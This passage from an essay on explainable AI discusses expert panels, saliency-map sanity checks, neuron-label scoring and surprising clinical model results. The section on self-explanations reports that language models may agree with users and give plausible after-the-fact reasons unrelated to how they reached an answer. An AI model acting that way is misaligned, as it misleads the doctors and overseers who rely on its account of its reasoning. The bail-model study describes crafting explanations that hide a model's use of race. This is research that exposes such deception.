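MacCoun quotes Charles Lord and colleagues, who diagnosed this mistake in a 1979 experiment on capital punishment. They gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty two invented studies with conflicting results. Each side rated the study that supported its view more highly, and then reported holding that view more strongly. Lord and colleagues objected mainly to participants using the evidence "to bolster the very theory or belief that initially 'justified' the processing bias", rather than to the uneven ratings. Later researchers have often failed to reproduce the strengthening of views, and Jern and colleagues show that it could be rational if participants made certain assumptions, for example that researchers tend to find what they want to find. The warning against using a belief to judge evidence and then counting that evidence as further support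 for the belief still holds.

Panel studies can double-count expert knowledge in a less visible way, when developers put that knowledge into the model and then ask experts whether they recognise it. Lella and colleagues did this when they kept only the variables they considered clinically important. Choosing variables like this may well improve a model, but that is a reason to trust the model more before the panel meets. It also makes agreement likely even if the model is flawed, so agreement becomes weaker evidence that the model is sound. Suppose, in the worked example, that because of the choice of variables, a faithful explanation of a flawed model had a 70% chance of agreeing with experts instead of 20%. Agreement would then raise the probability of soundness only from 0.60 to 0.63.

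An expert panel contributes nothing when the learning method already guarantees what the panel is asked to check. A physician who approves of the directions in a rule learnt under Pazzani and colleagues' monotonicity constraints confirms only that the constraints worked, because she would also have approved of the directions in a worthless rule learnt under them.

When researchers report that a model has "confirmed" the importance of glucose, they present its agreement with doctors as a discovery about medicine. A model built from variables that doctors chose cannot provide much independent support for that choice.

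Even evidence that a researcher has counted correctly may not be enough to act on. MacCoun gives a simple rule for how sure one must be before accepting a claim:

threshold = cost of wrongly accepting / (cost of wrongly accepting + cost of wrongly rejecting)

If a hospital considers adopting an unsound model nine times as bad as rejecting a sound one, it should require a probability of at least 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, that the model is sound. In the worked example, the panel's approval gave a probability of 0.72, and would have given 0.87 if the explanation had been known to be faithful, so both fall below the threshold. As MacCoun points out, a demanding threshold justifies caution in such decisions, but it does not justify reading the evidence differently.

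### Six reasons for preferring plausible explanations

Some researchers skip these inferences and treat plausibility as a goal in its own right, by choosing or tuning explanation methods to match what experts would say. Jin and colleagues, in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, identify six premises behind this practice:

1. Plausible explanations are easier to understand.
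2. They make a system more transparent.
3. They make it more trustworthy.
4. People judge one another's explanations by plausibility, so explanations from AI systems should imitate human ones.
5. A plausible explanation indicates that the model has learnt the features that people use.
6. A plausible explanation indicates that the prediction is good.

They conclude that none of these justifies using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods. Their replies mostly assume that the explanations are already reasonably faithful, and some are better than others.

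They argue that plausible features are sufficient but not necessary for understanding. Their example is a classifier that uses the flowers in a picture to tell bees from flies. A heat map over the flowers puzzles people, but when a line of text adds that the classifier used the flowers, people can follow how it reached its answer, even though flowers are a poor reason to call something a bee. This shows that people can understand an implausible explanation, but plausible features are not sufficient for understanding. Someone who sees a heat map over the bee's body can easily connect the bee they see with the classifier's answer, but may have no idea what the classifier would do with a half-hidden bee.

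They reply that plausibility cannot indicate transparency, which they equate with faithfulness. One computes a plausibility score by comparing an explanation with what people would say, and a faithfulness score by comparing the same explanation with the model. They argue that the two scores are independent once the explanation is fixed.

Even if plausibility and faithfulness are independent for a given explanation, one can still be evidence of the other. Two thermometers in a room have independent errors once the temperature is fixed, but the reading on one is still an excellent guide to the reading on the other, because both depend on the temperature. Plausibility and faithfulness likewise both depend on the explanation. A researcher asking whether plausible explanations tend to be faithful is comparing different explanations, so she is not holding the explanation fixed. In the worked example,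 too, agreement raised or lowered the probability of faithfulness.

The independence is also doubtful. It requires that only the explanation connects the experts' knowledge with the model, but doctors and medical models have both learnt from patients, and doctors often supplied the labels on which the models were trained. Suppose an engineer with no medical training knows from other tests that a classifier is sound, and its heat map is brightest over the lower left lung. If radiologists tell her that the disease is there, she has some reason to think the map faithful, because a sound classifier would probably have relied on that area. Their opinion is evidence of the map's faithfulness even though the map has not changed.

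An explanation's plausibility can be indirect evidence that it is faithful, but only if the model is probably sound and the explanation method does not make the model's reasoning look more plausible than it is. A researcher who could establish both would have little need for the plausibility score. Jin and colleagues are therefore right to advise against using plausibility to measure faithfulness, although their argument that the two are independent fails.

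In their reply about trust, Jin and colleagues distinguish trust in a single prediction from trust in the whole system. Plausible explanations raise trust in a prediction even when it is wrong, and a user who discovers she has accepted such a mistake may stop trusting the system altogether. They call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction a misleading explanation. They also prove that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, a person who uses it to decide when to accept the model's answers cannot be more accurate than both the model alone and herself alone. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time, a doctor is right 80% of the time, and she accepts its answer in 70% of cases and uses her own in the rest, the pair will be right in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 87% of cases, which is worse than the model alone.

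The result depends on plausibility alone determining whether the doctor accepts the model's answer. Suppose a doctor is sure and correct about 60 patients in 100 and guesses about the other 40, getting 80 right overall. The doctor could accept the model's answers for only those 40. If the model is right about 36 of them, the pair gets 96 patients right, however plausible the explanations are. But the explanations then contribute nothing, which is close to what Jin and colleagues wanted to show. They also prove that plausibility can help the pair outperform both members if explanations are sufficiently more plausible when the model is right than when it is wrong.

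The researchers reanalysed data from 35 neurosurgeons to show that plausibility affects acceptance. Each surgeon graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, giving a first opinion, then seeing the model's grade with a heat map, and then giving a final grade. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the heat map matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 when the final grade agreed with the model's and 3.82 when it did not. The difference is large, but its cause is uncertain. A surgeon whose first grade matched the model's would naturally agree with it in the final grade, and might rate the heat map higher for the same reason. The researchers adjusted for how easy each scan was, but this does not rule out that explanation.

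Their most convincing reply to the idea that AI explanations should imitate human ones is to compare an explanation method to a microscope or an MRI scanner, which is meant to show what is there. An explanation of a model should be judged against the model's own decision process, rather than a person's reasons for reaching the same answer.

If developers train a model so that its explanations look more like human ones, the model may come to rely on better features. This improves the model but doesn't change the explanation method. If they instead keep the model and pick the method that gives the most plausible explanations, the model makes the same mistakes, and more of them come with a convincing explanation. Among 16 methods applied to a brain-tumour classifier, those with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations. This almost has to happen, since raising plausibility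 across the board raises it for wrong predictions too. A misleading explanation can still be faithful, because the classifier may have relied on the tumour region, as the map shows, and graded the tumour wrongly.

The evidence so far that plausible explanations accompany good predictions is weak. Jin and colleagues report that in one of their earlier studies, plausibility did not differ significantly between right and wrong predictions in two medical imaging tasks. In another, on grading brain tumours, it correlated at around 0.3 to 0.4 with the quality of the prediction, which would be a weak signal but still of some use. They suggest selecting explanation methods for which this correlation is strong, so that an implausible explanation would warn a doctor that the prediction may be wrong. The value of plausibility would then depend on its measured link with correctness.

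### Judging an instrument by its results

If an explanation method is an instrument like a microscope, then a panel of experts that approves of it because its output looks right faces what the sociologist Harry Collins called the experimenter's regress. As Perovic (2017) summarises it in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, scientists consider an instrument good because it produces good results, and consider the results good because a good instrument produced them. Collins's main case was the dispute in the 1970s over Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. A good detector would register waves if they were reaching the earth and nothing if they were not, but physicists needed a good detector to find out whether they were. Collins argued that experiment alone could not break such a circle, and that scientists broke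 it by agreeing on other grounds.

An expert panel can reason in the same circle. The experts judge the heat map accurate because it shows the classifier using the diseased lung, as a competent classifier would, and they judge the classifier competent because an accurate heat map shows it doing so. The circle stops because the experts find the whole account satisfactory, which is the sort of outside agreement that Collins described.

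The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that scientists can reasonably get around this by calibrating, which means testing the instrument on something they already understand before they trust it on something they don't. If a spectrometer reproduces the known spectrum of hydrogen, scientists have some reason to trust its readings of an unknown gas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* treats calibration as one of several strategies for cases in which nobody can check a result with a different kind of instrument. Where such a check is possible, it is also persuasive, because two instruments that work on different physical principles are unlikely to produce the same false pattern. Applying that reasoning to explanation methods requires care, since two methods that researchers adopted because their output looked sensible may well agree and both be wrong.

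Calibrating an explanation method means testing it on a model whose reasoning the researchers already know. For example, they could train a classifier on X-rays where only the hospital's stamp predicts the diagnosis, confirm that its answers change when the stamp does, and check whether the heat map highlights the stamp. Jin and colleagues mention two studies of roughly this kind. In one, three types of explanation method were only sometimes reliable at revealing irrelevant signals that image classifiers had learnt to use. In the other, which concerned enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, two of the six methods scored well at detecting a known confounder. These are poor results for methods that researchers had been using to inspect medical models, and a panel of radiologists could not have discovered them just by looking at the maps.

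Collins replied to Franklin that the electrical pulses of known size used to calibrate gravitational-wave detectors are only a substitute for gravitational waves, and somebody has to decide whether the two are similar enough. The same objection applies to testing a heat map with a stamp in the corner of a scan. The stamp is simple and compact, so a method that finds it might still miss a model's reliance on the scan's overall contrast. But researchers who study a model are much better placed than Weber was, because they can alter the scan in any way they like and run the real model again. Weber could not switch off the gravitational waves to see whether his detector's signal disappeared.

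Calibration also makes the panel more informative. If calibration had raised the probability that the explanation in the worked example was faithful from 0.5 to 0.9 before any expert saw it, the panel's approval would have raised the probability of soundness from 0.60 to 0.84, rather than to 0.72.

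## Explanations that satisfy experts without describing the model

The more often a panel of experts would approve of an explanation that misdescribes the model, the less their approval shows that an explanation is accurate. Experts could often approve of such explanations for several reasons. The explanation method may largely copy the input, so that experts recognise their own subject in the result. Developers may build or choose explanations to match what experts want to see. Or the experts may see only examples that suit the explanation.

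### Heat maps that copy the image

Suppose a classifier identifies the bird in a photograph as a junco, and a heat map highlights its beak and the edge of its wing. An ornithologist would probably find the map sensible, since she might use the same features herself. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps like this depend on the classifier at all.

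The researchers used Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. They replaced its weights (the numbers set during training) with random ones in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output, until nothing the network had learnt was left. At each step they computed new heat maps and compared them with those from the trained network.

Maps of plain gradients changed substantially, as did those from GradCAM, which draws a coarse map from one of the network's late layers. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same throughout. This method works backwards from the output, as plain gradients do, but discards negative values on the way. Maps from Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided-backpropagation map, didn't change either. The ornithologist would have found the unchanged maps just as sensible for a network that was guessing.

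The researchers also trained a network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels. The network could only memorise the labels, so it did no better than chance on new digits. Its guided-backpropagation map for a zero looked somewhat different from the map for a network trained on the correct labels, but it still marked most of the digit as relevant.

Some methods copy the image because they multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness, or do something close to that. Integrated gradients is one of them. Here is the multiplication for four neighbouring pixels, the middle two of which belong to a white digit on a black background (the numbers are invented):

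| Brightness | Gradient, trained network | Score | Gradient, random network | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | −0.3 | −0.27 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.16 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Black pixels have a brightness of zero, so their score is zero whatever the network has learnt, and both maps show the shape of the digit. The signs of the scores differ, but many heat maps show only their size. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same thing in Inception v3. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the integrated-gradients map still showed the junco's outline, although the signed scores no longer correlated with the original ones.

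Other maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The researchers explain this with a single-layer network, which slides a small filter across the image and sets negative responses to zero. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby responses are positive. That pattern is constant across an evenly coloured area but changes at an edge, so the gradient changes there too, and the edge appears in the map even if the filter's numbers are random. The researchers warn that anyone who takes the highlighted edges for the reason behind a prediction risks confirmation bias.

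Later researchers have mostly accepted that an explanation should depend on the model, but they have found that methods can wrongly pass or fail this test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) review several cases in which a method failed for a reason other than ignoring the model. Integrated gradients, for example, passes if one keeps the signs of the scores. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation then passed the test, as plain gradients did.

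Binder and colleagues add that a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same after layers are randomised. If a network's lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them cannot respond to it either, so the lake should stay blank in the map. In networks where some connections skip layers, randomising one layer may hardly affect the output, and then the map should hardly change. A map of random speckle, however, passes the test easily, because two such maps have nothing in common. Binder and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the test to rank methods.

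They also found that guided backpropagation, which does badly on the test, was better than plain gradients or integrated gradients at picking out regions that changed the output when blurred. This may be because the main object in a photograph often has the sharpest edges, so a method that finds edges also finds what the classifier relies on. Such a map would be right by coincidence, and on a chest X-ray it might highlight the hospital's stamp whether or not the classifier used it.

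Researchers still run the test in 2026, though more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic and cites its shortcomings. *Playing the network backward* (2026) shows that a method can copy part of the image and still respond to the model. LIME and the related KernelSHAP divide an image into patches of neighbouring pixels, based on the image alone, and score each patch. After randomisation, their maps for two networks ranked the pixels quite differently from the original maps, but the local structure of the new maps still correlated with that of the originals at about 0.86. A radiologist might be impressed that a LIME map follows the contour of a lung, but the contour would come from the X-ray, not the classifier.

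### Explanations built or chosen to please

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, set out to make misleading explanations. They studied bail decisions, in which a judge must decide whether a defendant is likely to flee or commit another crime before trial. They first showed 47 law students the 37 facts recorded about each defendant in a set of court data, and asked which a model should use and which it should leave out. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous jail terms and failures to appear in court.

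The researchers then built a model the students ought to distrust. It used race and gender, ignored the two facts the students most wanted it to use, and was right about 83% of the time. The model was a set of if-then rules, so people could read it directly. An algorithm also produced three explanations of the model, each a simpler-looking set of rules that gave nearly the same outputs. The algorithm could exclude particular facts from an explanation and favour the use of others.

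Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Same output as the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
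| Explanation A | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation B | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation C | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

The percentages fit groups of 11, 10, 10 and 8, which add up to 39 rather than 41, so one student's answer changes a figure by about ten points. The gap between explanations B and C could therefore easily be chance, but the difference between one student in 11 and seven in eight is too large to explain that way. The students' comments also indicate that they looked mainly for race and gender. The experiment shows that explanation C hid a fault that the rules would have revealed, but because no group judged the model without an explanation, it doesn't show that C raised trust above what students would have felt with no information.

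The students were right to object to a model that used race, but explanation C removed the evidence that it did. Telling them beforehand that the explanations showed only correlations did not keep them from being misled.

Explanation C could match 98.2% of the model's outputs without mentioning race because other facts in the data correlate with race. Suppose that everyone in the records who lives north of a river is Black and everyone who lives south of it is white. A model that uses only race and an explanation that uses only the address will then agree on every record. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match a model's outputs perfectly and still rely on entirely different facts. They call this match "fidelity", but it is weaker than faithfulness, which requires the explanation to describe what the model bases its outputs on.

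Explanations can also end up pleasing people without anyone meaning to deceive them. Suppose a classifier is right about 90 scans out of 100, and a developer has to choose between two heat-map methods. Radiologists find one method's maps convincing for 40% of scans and the other's for 80%, and neither percentage depends on whether the classifier is right.

| Share of maps that convince | Convincing maps for the 90 right outputs | Convincing maps for the 10 wrong outputs |
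|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36 | 4 |
| 80% | 72 | 8 |

If the developer picks the more convincing method, eight of the ten mistakes come with a convincing map instead of four. With either method, one convincing map in ten accompanies a mistake, so a convincing map is no sign that the output is right. A radiologist who takes a second look whenever a map seems odd would re-examine six of the mistakes with the less convincing method and only two with the other. (She would also re-examine 54 correct outputs instead of 18, so the more convincing method does save her some work.)

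In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin and colleagues found this pattern in the comparison of 16 methods mentioned earlier. The methods explained how five similarly trained networks graded brain tumours on the same 74 MRI scans. At the networks' average accuracy, about 39 of the 370 grades would be wrong. The researchers measured plausibility as the share of an explanation map's highlighted features that fell inside a human-drawn tumour outline. They counted an explanation as misleading if its plausibility was high but the network gave the correct grade a low probability. Methods with higher average plausibility tended to have a higher percentage of misleading explanations, and the rank correlation was high.

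The 16 methods also differed in faithfulness, which could have affected the result. Jin and colleagues saw the same tendency among five methods with similar, relatively high faithfulness scores, though five are too few for a statistical test. Two of the five were guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, whose maps had stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network, so two measures of faithfulness conflict here too.

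A method that pleases experts on one model may not please them on another. Across twelve methods, average plausibility on the tumour task correlated only moderately with average plausibility on a knee-injury task. A developer who picks the method a panel liked best is therefore relying on a preference that depends partly on the model the panel saw.

### Labels that fit the chosen examples

Many XAI papers offer a few reasonable-looking examples as evidence, and Nauta and colleagues point out that these may be cherry-picked. Such selection is often part of the method for evaluating labels of internal features. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) say in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that perhaps the most common test of a neuron's label is to show people the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and ask whether the label describes them.

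Their example shows what this test misses. A neuron responds to pets. Researchers run it on six pictures, and it is active on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Four possible labels would score as follows:

| Label | Active pictures that fit the label | Pictures fitting the label on which the neuron is active | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
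| cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

People who see only the active pictures are in effect filling in only the first column of figures, where "animal" scores as well as "pet". They would have to see the bear, the monkey and the flamingo to discover that "animal" is too broad. Zoologists would have the same difficulty, because the label fits every picture they see.

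Oikarinen and colleagues devised two checks for the measures that researchers use to score labels. One check randomly removes half of the cases to which a label applies, which makes the label too narrow. The other adds cases to which it doesn't apply, which makes it too broad. A good measure should give the altered label a lower score. Only five of 18 measures passed both checks, among them intersection over union and ordinary correlation. Several commonly used measures failed at least one. The researchers consider passing both checks necessary but not sufficient for a measure to be reliable.

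The choice of dataset can mislead people even if nobody picks the examples by hand. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that neurons in a language model seemed to stand for one concept on one dataset and a different one on another. For instance, the texts that activate a neuron most strongly might all concern blood sugar in a collection of medical notes, but desserts in a collection of recipes. An endocrinologist who saw only the medical notes would readily accept the label "blood sugar", even though it wouldn't fit the neuron's behaviour on the recipes.

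A label can even be accurate for a network that has learnt nothing. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, mentions a 2026 finding by Heap and colleagues that the usual measures give good scores to sparse autoencoders trained on transformers (the networks on which most language models are built) with random weights. Random weights scramble information about the words in a text but don't necessarily destroy it, so a feature might still respond only to "insulin". The label "insulin" would then correctly describe when the feature is active, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network had learnt.

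Language models now do much of the scoring that people used to do, and Chen found that they can do well on tests that do not require a good label. In one such test, called fuzzing, a language model reads a feature's label and some short texts with certain tokens (words or parts of words) marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Chen examined stored results for 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the website Neuronpedia. The software had cut each text around the point where the feature was most active, so in 91.3% of the texts that activated a feature, the activity peaked on the middle token.

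A simple rule can exploit this by ignoring the label and answering "yes" whenever the middle token carries a mark. Its accuracy, averaged over texts that did and didn't activate the feature, was 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models given the labels. The comparison is somewhat uncertain, because Neuronpedia does not store the marks and Chen had to reconstruct them from the software. If the marks on inactive texts were in random places instead, the rule would score 88.0% and would no longer beat the language models significantly often. But another rule, which uses only the number of marked tokens, scored 96.9% and does not depend on where the marks were.

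Chen found no sign that the language models had used the position of the mark. In the few cases where the position pointed to the wrong answer, the models rarely chose that answer. Their scores may therefore reflect the labels, but a high score on this test is weak evidence of that when a scorer could do better without reading the labels.

### Models that explain themselves

A language model can also explain its own output in words. If a doctor asks why a patient is at risk of gestational diabetes, it may reply that her glucose is high and that obesity makes the body less sensitive to insulin. Specialists are especially likely to accept such an explanation because the model learnt from much the same literature as they did, so it can give the textbook reasons for a diagnosis whatever actually produced it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* links plausibility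 to the stories people construct afterwards to justify what they did, and a model's explanation of its own output could easily be such a story.

The opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons why self-explanations are so plausible. Developers train language models to give coherent and helpful answers, and the models tend to agree with their users. A doctor who mentions that she suspects obesity may therefore get an explanation that features it. The paper cites studies in which people often found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

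It also gives reasons to doubt that self-explanations are faithful. A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, without access to information about how it reached its answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues want evaluators to take expertise into account, because a doctor may notice flawed reasoning that would impress a layperson. This is a good reason to have doctors check the medical content of an explanation, but their expertise does not enable them to judge whether it describes how the model reached its answer.

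Testing self-explanations is harder than testing heat maps. Herrewijnen and colleagues consider tests that remove the cited words unsuitable for language models, which may answer the same question differently when asked twice or change their answer when a comma is deleted. Without the relevant words, the models may also rely on what they learnt in training. Some of these problems seem manageable, because researchers can repeat each test many times and compare the effect of removing the cited words with the effect of removing others.

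Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather use self-explanations as arguments for people to weigh. A model might list the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the doctor would then decide. This seems sensible but hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. If the explanation includes a patient's glucose level of 120 mg/dL, the doctor can check the record and act on it, whether or not the figure influenced the model. She needs faithfulness when she wants to know something about the model, such as whether it would make the same mistake with the next patient.

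### Telling empty explanations from informative ones

It would be a mistake to conclude from these failures that plausible explanations are generally empty. Plain gradients and GradCAM did respond when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network. Even a suspicious appearance proves little. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a heat-map method whose maps can look like the output of an edge detector. When the researchers randomised every layer of the network, the new maps and the old ones shared only about 4% of the area that they covered between them, on average over 100 photographs. Maps that merely traced edges would have stayed much the same. (A very noisy method would also have produced a low figure, so the result rules out copying but does not establish that the maps are faithful.)

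Labels can also be informative, even when they are far from a complete description of a feature. Chen had a commercial model predict the activity of 49 features from their labels, using texts cut at random points so that the position of the peak no longer revealed the answer. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activity, compared with 0.013 when the labels were shuffled.

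These cases differ in whether the explanation changes when a researcher changes something that a faithful explanation would have to reflect. If the same method gives equally convincing results for a network with random weights, or if another label scores just as well in place of the original, the explanation's plausibility is no evidence about the model. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which proposes a way of interpreting a model's neurons, makes two tests of this kind a condition of using its method. Researchers should not interpret a reading that looks no different from what the arithmetic or the sampling alone would produce.

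*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can pass both the test that randomises weights and the test that randomises labels and still be uninformative. The misleading explanation of the bail model would probably have passed both, because an algorithm had fitted its rules to the model's outputs, so a randomised model would have produced different rules. To expose it, a researcher would have to change only a defendant's race in the records and run the model again. Some of the model's outputs would change, but the explanation would predict no change. Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students query the model through software that could show its behaviour separately by race and gender, and only one trusted the model.

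The same approach works for a model's explanation of its own output. If the explanation for a woman's high risk rating is her glucose, a researcher can lower the glucose value in her record and ask the model again several times. If the rating stays high and the explanation changes to her weight, the first explanation was at best incomplete.

Researchers can also include decoy explanations, known to be empty, and measure how often experts approve of them. In the gestational-diabetes study, specialists agreed with 82% of the graph network's risk factors. If they had also agreed with 80% of the factors from a network trained on shuffled diagnoses, the 82% would have been almost no evidence that the real network had learnt anything about the disease. That result is quite possible, given how the researchers had chosen the variables.

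## What it means when experts find a result implausible

Decoys show how strongly a panel's approval supports a result, but a panel can also object. In the worked example with sound and flawed models, an objection changed the probability that a model was sound more than approval did. That example did not account for experts who misread a result or hold mistaken beliefs, or for a model that had found something the experts did not know.

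### Six causes of a surprising result

Suppose obstetricians on a panel learn that, according to a model, a higher body mass index lowers the risk of gestational diabetes. They call this implausible. At least six things could have happened:

| Possible cause | What might have happened | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| An accident of the data | The clinics put the heaviest women on a diet early in pregnancy, so fewer of them developed the disease. | The pattern disappears in records from clinics that do not do this. |
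| Several equally accurate models | The data leave the direction of the effect open, and training happened to produce a model in which risk falls. | Retraining on other samples often gives the opposite direction, or forcing the risk to rise costs no accuracy. |
| An unfaithful explanation | The model's predictions rise with the index, but the explanation method reports the wrong sign. | Someone raises the index in the records and runs the model again, and the predicted risk goes up. |
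| A misreading by the expert | The graph shows the chance of staying healthy, and the obstetricians took it for the risk of disease. | An obstetrician explains in her own words what the graph shows and gets it wrong. |
| An error in expert belief | The obstetricians learnt the rule from studies of a different population. | New data on patients, gathered without the model, contradict the belief. |
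| A discovery | Extra weight protects some group of women whom nobody had studied separately. | The pattern holds in new data and lets people predict or do something they could not before. |

These causes can occur together, and the experts and the model can both be wrong about a subject. Some checks take a minute, such as asking an obstetrician what she thinks a graph shows or changing a record and running the model again, but gathering new data on patients can take years.

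### Asthma and pneumonia

A well-known surprising result came from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one program in the project produced if-then rules, including one that gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients.

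*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a AAAS conference abstract by a member of the project, describes how the team asked its doctors about the rule. The doctors said it was probably a true pattern in the data. They considered asthma very serious in a pneumonia patient, so they thought most asthmatics had probably gone straight into hospital, and perhaps into intensive care. Asthmatics probably also notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. Caruana and colleagues add that the intensive treatment worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other patients.

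Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 in 100 asthmatics with pneumonia would die with ordinary care, that intensive care reduces this to 5, and that 11 in 100 other patients die. If every asthmatic gets intensive care, the records show a death rate of 5% for asthmatics and 11% for everyone else. A model that predicts these rates describes its data correctly, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would send home asthmatics with a 20% risk of dying.

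The doctors were therefore right to object to the rule as a guide to admission. Anyone might have found it odd, but the doctors could also explain how the records had come about. More records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatics in them would have received the same intensive care.

The evidence for the doctors' explanation is limited. Caruana and colleagues state it as a fact, but the doctors in the conference abstract call it only probable. The most direct test would be to give some asthmatics less care and count the deaths, but Caruana (2017) notes in *Transparent ML* that collecting the correct data for asthma would be unethical.

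The rule also made the team doubt its neural networks, which were the project's most accurate models. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 0.5.) The team assumed that the networks had learnt the asthma pattern too. It knew several ways to correct that, but nobody could tell what else the networks had learnt. They might, for example, have rated pregnant women as low-risk because doctors had treated them aggressively as well. The team decided to go ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression, where it could change the weight for asthma directly.

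Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a readable model that was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843). The model calculates a risk score by adding values from 46 graphs, one for each variable, and ten more for pairs of variables. It again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspected that these last two groups had also received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can correct such a model by setting a graph to zero or redrawing it, but the researchers wanted further investigation before changing the graphs for lung disease and chest pain.

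Other surprises in the same model had different causes. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, where most healthy people fall, because the data contained no patients in that range. Hospital staff had recorded a normal heart rate as zero. The graph for age had small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the jump at 67, since it could affect people's activity and insurance, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. But they also say that the jump at 86 may be an artefact, and propose retraining on another sample to see whether it persists. This check is sensible because an expert can usually think of a reason for a jump after seeing it.

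### Nine constraints on a prostate-cancer model

The asthma rule described a real pattern in the hospitals' records, but other surprising results have little support even in the data the model learnt from. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) studied such results in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*. They used the records of 85,432 patients with prostate cancer who were diagnosed in 2004 or 2005 and treated with surgery or radiotherapy. A gradient-boosting model used 23 features to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment. About three quarters of the patients survived that long.

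The researchers asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. They kept the features on which most of the five agreed and discussed these with their main clinical collaborator. This left nine, all of which the clinicians expected to lower survival:

- age at diagnosis
- a score for other illnesses
- the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood that doctors use as a marker of the disease
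- four measures of the cancer's stage
- two grades, called Gleason patterns, of how abnormal the cancer cells look

The researchers first trained an unconstrained model on 68,345 patients. Its partial dependence curves for PSA, tumour stage and one of the Gleason patterns went up and down instead of falling steadily. This happened even at values that many patients had, so a shortage of cases was not the only cause. They then retrained the model with monotonicity constraints on all nine features, and the new curves never rose. Both models had an AUC of 0.77 on the 17,087 patients held out for testing.

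Vallon and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 samples of each size. The constrained models did better with 100 or 200 patients, and the two kinds performed about equally well with more. The difference in their behaviour shrank as the training sets grew but levelled off above zero.

### Underspecification

A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on test data but behave differently in other ways. Correlated variables are one reason this happens. Suppose that PSA and tumour stage, each scored from 0 to 5, nearly always rise together, and that two models calculate a patient's danger as follows:

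- model A: 2 × PSA + 2 × stage
- model B: 5 × PSA − 1 × stage

For a patient with a PSA score of 3 and a stage of 3, both models predict a danger of 12. The models agree whenever the two scores are equal, so if nearly all patients are like that, a test of accuracy cannot distinguish between them. But in model B, a more advanced tumour lowers the predicted danger. For the rare patient with a PSA score of 1 and a stage of 4, model A predicts a danger of 10 and model B predicts 1.

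An oncologist would rightly find model B's weight for stage implausible. The data barely constrained this weight, and training happened to produce this value, so it is not evidence that advanced tumours are harmless. The oncologist's objection is useful here because it adds information that the data lack.

Vallon and colleagues showed that underspecification has limits by forcing all nine features in the wrong direction, so that predicted survival could never fall with age or stage. Accuracy fell at every training-set size. The data therefore contained evidence that these features, taken together, lower survival, but could not show whether the small rises in the unconstrained curves were real.

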